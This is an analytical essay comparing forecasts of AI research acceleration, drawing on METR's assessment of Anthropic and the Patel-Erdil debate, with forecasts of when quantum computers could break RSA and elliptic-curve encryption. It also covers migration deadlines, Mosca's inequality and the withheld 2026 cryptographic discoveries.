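The evidence for faster research comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

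The published part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, that share implies it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

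METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also tested the effect on individual researchers. People used one of two models to make a training program run faster. Those using the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single, easily scored task. The gain over working without AI could be larger, since the pilot compared two models released within the same year.

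An acceleration like this should shorten the doubling time of time horizons. If progress became twice as fast, a doubling time of four months would fall to two, but Kinniment and colleagues found 3.6 months. One likely reason is that they tested public models, whereas the assessment of Anthropic included unreleased ones. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

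Whether the trend keeps steepening depends on whether faster research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That forecast covers one company for one year, so it gives little support for extending the curve to 2030.

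### Patel and Erdil on the same evidence

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, whose work on algorithmic progress appears in the previous section, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

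Patel starts with mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He accepts that it did this without showing much ability to ask deep questions or invent new theories. But he thinks AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a method makes models better, and they can test that. Many advances also come from combining existing ideas. Patel cites a researcher who thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

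He also cites Anthropic's statement that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees with sceptics that today's models do many office jobs poorly. He says he has argued for a year and a half that the models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job. He expects AI research to be automated first, and the resulting systems to overcome those weaknesses.

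Erdil has previously argued that automating the thinking in research speeds it up less than one might expect, because research also needs experiments, which take computing power. If he is right, rapid progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about AI research, because proofs need no experiments. METR's finding of a doubled pace supports Patel's view, since Anthropic's researchers need experiments too, but the models' poor results on open-ended tasks support Erdil's, at least for jobs outside AI research.

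Their dates are closer than they look, because full automation is a harder condition than matching experts, and Erdil's 20% is a large probability for so drastic an event. In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their 20% and 50% were not very far apart. If 2029 arrives without such an AI, that will be only modest evidence for Erdil's view, since he gave that outcome an 80% chance and Kokotajlo gave it 50%.

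### Compared with trends in quantum hardware

Quantum forecasters have no measure of output like the time horizon, because the largest number factored has stayed flat while the hardware improved. They have to extrapolate qubit counts and error rates instead. A time horizon reflects both more computing power and better algorithms, so an AI forecaster can extend one curve instead of the two needed for the earlier RSA calculation.

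Forecasting mistakes also show up sooner with a graded measure. Within two years of METR's first forecast, results from new models had shown that a seven-month doubling time was too long. By contrast, people can read Willow's result as either ahead of Sevilla and Riedel's forecast or behind it.

The AI trend has a less clear endpoint than the quantum one, because nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough. Gidney's attack needs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, and a machine either can or can't run them reliably. METR chose a one-month horizon as a milestone, but replacing a researcher might take a horizon of a year. AI would reach that 13 months after the one-month milestone at the latest doubling time, or 25 months after it at the original one.

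The closest quantum counterpart to the time horizon would be the number of logical operations a machine can perform before one fails. On Quantinuum's Helios, that is about 14,000 for two-qubit operations at code distance 5. This number can rise long before a machine factors any number of interest, and the attack determines how high it must get. But researchers have only recently begun to measure it on logical qubits, so there is no long record to extrapolate yet.

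Quantum computers do little to help design better quantum computers, so their progress has no feedback of the kind METR found at Anthropic. AI can still help a code-breaking quantum computer arrive sooner by finding attacks that need fewer gates, as GPT-6 Astra has already done. AI would probably help less with the hardware, because someone still has to build and test the chips.

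## Acting before the forecasts agree: deadlines and withheld results

Organisations that rely on RSA or elliptic curves must decide when to replace them, while forecasts for a code-breaking quantum computer range from about 2029 to after 2050. Replacing encryption takes years, and an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the machine exists. In *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats*, Woollacott (2026) reports that this "harvest now, decrypt later" attack is a leading concern for security agencies.

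### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who co-runs the yearly expert survey, proposed a simple test for whether an organisation should already be acting. Its data are at risk if

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the organisation needs to replace its encryption, and z is the number of years until a CRQC exists.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, and replacing its encryption takes 8 years, from the start of 2027 to the start of 2035. The last records sent with the old encryption must stay secret until 2045. If a CRQC arrives at the start of 2041, an attacker who has recorded the hospital's traffic can read every record sent with the old encryption since the start of 2031 while it is still sensitive. The table compares this plan with one that takes four years.

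| CRQC arrives at the start of | Sensitive records exposed, 8-year plan | Sensitive records exposed, 4-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 10 years' worth | 6 years' worth |
| 2041 | 4 years' worth | none |
| 2050 | none | none |

The hospital cannot protect records it has already sent. The four-year plan protects an extra four years of records if the machine arrives by 2041, fewer if it arrives between 2041 and 2045, and none after that. The hospital therefore needs a forecaster to estimate the chance of a machine by the early 2040s, and its choice doesn't depend on whether the median date is 2050 or 2070.

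Suppose the faster plan costs an extra $2 million, and exposing four years of records would cost $100 million. The faster plan is then worth the money if the chance of a machine by 2041 is above 2%. Even Sevilla and Riedel's extrapolation, with its median of 2050, gives a chance slightly above 5%. Two forecasters with the same median of 2055 could give the hospital opposite advice if one puts the chance by 2041 at 5% and the other at 1%.

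The weak point in this calculation is the $100 million figure, which is right only if somebody with the machine chooses to attack this hospital. Gidney's 2025 design takes five days per key, or about 70 keys a year, and its first owner would probably be a government with more valuable targets. If the chance of an attack on the hospital is one in 20, the break-even probability rises from 2% to 40%, and the slower plan would be better under many forecasts. A foreign ministry can't count on being ignored, so a small probability of an early machine is a much stronger reason for it to hurry.

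Some assets will fail Mosca's test whatever anyone does. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins vulnerable to a quantum computer are dormant, in many cases because their owners have lost the private keys. Without the keys, nobody can move the coins to better encryption, so y is infinite. At $77,000 each, 2.3 million bitcoins would be worth about $180 billion to the first person able to take them.

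### Where the deadlines came from

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft timetable in November 2024. A NIST official summarised it in a presentation as deprecating the vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035 (Regenscheid, 2026). Organisations may still use a deprecated algorithm if they accept the risk. The draft's table, which *NIST's Roadmap* reproduces, applied the 2030 date only to weaker keys such as RSA-2048.

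NIST issued the final version in October 2026 as *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, at every approved key size (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). This fits the quantum threat better than the draft did, because longer keys only delay an attacker who has a quantum computer.

The 2035 deadline was based on a judgement of what was feasible, not on a forecast of when a quantum computer would be able to break encryption. It comes from a 2022 White House memorandum, which set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk "as is feasible" by that year. NIST estimates that adopting the new algorithms everywhere could take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Counting from August 2024, when NIST released the first post-quantum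 standards, adoption would finish between 2034 and 2044, so the deadline is near the early end of that range.

By Mosca's test, 2035 is still late for long-lived secrets. If an agency finishes in 2035 and has records that must stay secret for ten years, it is relying on no CRQC existing before 2045. The latest expert panel gives a 51–70% chance of one by 2040.

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that sets earlier deadlines for the most sensitive federal systems. They must use post-quantum methods for agreeing encryption keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Doing the keys first makes sense because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, but generally can't forge a signature until a quantum computer that can break encryption exists. EconoTimes reports that government auditors checked 24 federal agencies in 2026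 for three kinds of preparation and found that none had fully dealt with all three. Some lacked complete lists of the systems they would have to change.

Other deadlines fall around the same time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Australia plans to complete its transition by 2030 (GSMA, *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*). In March 2026 Google brought its recommended deadline forward to 2029, a year earlier than the date most organisations were using (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

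Scott Aaronson gave some support to that date the following month. According to *Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026), Aaronson reported that quantum hardware experts now expect a code-breaking machine by around 2029. Ivezic calls this only "plausible" in the headline. An event that experts expect should have a chance above 50%, whereas a plausible one might have a 10% chance. In 2024, Mosca and Piani's panel put the chance of such a machine by 2029 at 5–14%.

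There are reasons to doubt the stronger reading. Only five months earlier, Aaronson had described a fault-tolerant run of Shor's algorithm by November 2028 as a live possibility, and factoring 15 would have counted. Going from factoring 15 to breaking a real key by the end of 2029 would take extremely fast scaling. Hardware experts may know about unpublished progress at their companies, but they may also be too optimistic about their own machines. Still, for anyone whose secrets must stay safe for ten years, even a 10% chance of a broken key by 2029 would be a good reason to start now.

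### The case against haste

Mosca's test doesn't account for the damage a rushed migration can do. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) worries about a repeat of the Y2K upgrades without the years of planning and testing. He argues that a rushed migration will cost far more than a planned one and could take down important systems during the work.

The new algorithms also have larger signatures and keys. In Regenscheid's comparison, a signature from one of the new standards takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for 3,072-bit RSA. That standard's public key takes 1,312 bytes, compared with 64 for a 256-bit elliptic curve. The extra size is a particular problem for blockchains. Babbush and colleagues recall that earlier proposals to increase Bitcoin's bandwidth requirements led to disputes and split the network.

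A replacement could also turn out to be flawed. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that an unreleased Claude model had found about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The results include a new theoretical attack. Matishak and Martin quote the company as saying they have no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Outside cryptographers concluded that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

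An organisation can protect itself against this by using an old and a new algorithm together, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST warns that such hybrid systems add complexity, cost and new security risks. The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends "cryptographic agility", or building systems so that their owners can quickly swap one algorithm for another. Agility matters most for equipment that stays in use for decades, because its owners may not be able to change the encryption without replacing the hardware.

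Frequent alarms may also lead people to ignore warnings. The 372-qubit claim of 2022 was discredited within days, and Sabin writes that viral rumours about AI breaking encryption proved overblown.

These objections are stronger against a panicked switch than against an early start. Most organisations will have to replace their encryption anyway, and one that lists its systems and tests the new algorithms now is less likely to need a rushed migration later. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said of the British deadlines, "These aren't optional," and rejected the excuse that code-breaking quantum computers "may never turn up."

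### A proof that hides the attack

Some of the evidence about how soon encryption will fail is no longer public. In spring 2026 Babbush and colleagues announced that they had two circuits for breaking the 256-bit elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin. One uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,450 and 70 million. Both need at least 70 times fewer Toffoli gates than Gidney's attack on RSA-2048. They estimate that the attack would take under half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates for the same problem.

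The researchers, most of whom work at Google, kept the circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Software tests the secret circuit on inputs derived from the circuit itself, so the researchers can't choose easy ones. Anyone can use a short certificate to check that the software ran properly and that a circuit of the stated size passed the tests.

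The proof covers only the logical qubits and gates. The number of physical qubits depends on the usual assumptions about error rates and the surface code. Other researchers can repeat that part of the calculation because the assumptions are public.

Babbush and colleagues think quantum computing has advanced far enough that publishing better attacks in detail would be unwise. They still want trustworthy estimates to be public, so that people know how close the threat is. They add that an unsupported estimate could itself harm a cryptocurrency, whose value depends partly on confidence in its security.

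Forecasters can use these proven numbers directly in their models, but they can no longer see which part of the attack takes the most resources, so they can't tell where the next large reduction might come from.

The plateau in the estimate for RSA-2048 since May 2025 is probably real, although secrecy makes the evidence for it weaker than it would have been in 2024. Other researchers have continued to publish in full without finding a large reduction. Google wants estimates to be public, so it would probably have announced a new number if it had found a better RSA attack. But it might have one that it has not described, since Gidney is one of the researchers behind the elliptic-curve result.

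### The December 2026 warnings

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced the AI companies' discoveries and played down any immediate threat. But the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and eight technology companies supported the call. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), a mathematical cryptographer called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

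Many people assumed the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice results from two days earlier. Whitehouse corrected this on 3 December. He said the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He expected any use of the discovery to remain "the domain of national security", out of reach of ordinary criminals.

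Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a programming error won't remove them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

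Outsiders have searched the official guidance for clues about the discovery. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes the NSA's instruction to organisations to look for certain algorithms, including all elliptic curves except two large ones. According to Soghoian, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers that the discovery may be an attack by ordinary computers on widely used 256-bit curves. Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that somebody had broken one such curve, P-256, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people.

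The advice about key sizes gives Valsorda's theory some support. A quantum computer that could break a 256-bit curve would not need to be enormously larger to break a 384-bit one, so allowing the larger curves makes more sense as a defense against a non-quantum attack. The NSA's suggestion of 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap also fits the theory.

But the NSA's list may be unrelated to the discovery and simply repeat the agency's existing rules. Garrett explains that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving another out doesn't mean it is insecure. Matishak and Martin add that none of the listed algorithms had approval for US national security systems anyway.

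The lack of detail encouraged more alarming theories. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) says Prince's "do not ignore this" caused a stir before he retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidance. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The companies' statement does not support those fears.

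### What silence tells a forecaster

Officials would probably withhold the details whether the discovery was minor or serious, so their silence is only weak evidence that it is serious. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that the discovery will lead to practical attacks within a few years. If officials would keep quiet in 95% of serious cases and 80% of minor ones, their silence raises that chance only to 23%.

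Actions that cost money are better evidence. If companies were three times as likely to bring their migration forward by years after a serious discovery as after a minor one, the decision by Anthropic and OpenAI would raise the chance that the discovery was serious from 23% to 47%. These probabilities are invented, and the two companies may have other motives, such as protecting valuable models from foreign intelligence services. Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery through classified channels and left its timetable unchanged, which is evidence against a serious discovery.

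NIST's next timetable should be informative for the same reason. On 3 December, NIST asked cryptographers to reconsider how long the current algorithms will remain adequate. According to Soghoian, it also promised a faster schedule for retiring them, five weeks after publishing its final schedule. Moving the schedule up by a year would suggest ordinary caution, but a 2028 deadline would suggest that officials know something worse.

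Forecasters should also allow for a delay before they hear of a break. The companies had known of the weaknesses for some time, possibly months, while nothing unusual appeared in the public record. Outsiders can't tell how long such delays usually last. Soghoian points out that the last well-documented American codebreaking successes date from the Second World War, and that the documents Edward Snowden leaked contained very little about the NSA's codebreaking. It is also secret whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses.

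If the new attack needs only ordinary computers, it doesn't change the date of the first CRQC. But an organisation that relied on a quantum forecast alone would expect the algorithms the attack affects to stay secure for longer than they will. In Mosca's inequality, z would have to be the number of years until anyone can break the encryption by any method.

### Withheld evidence about AI

AI forecasters also depend on private evidence. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's assessment of the company have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. A zero-knowledge proof like Google's would not help much, because software can check a circuit but not a judgement about what has made research faster.

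Anthropic has also acted on a forecast. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, and the company can meet it by observing the acceleration or only expecting it. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. As with encryption, waiting for proof could leave too little time to prepare. But outsiders can't test Anthropic's expectations about models they have never seen, and the company decides how much of its evidence to release.
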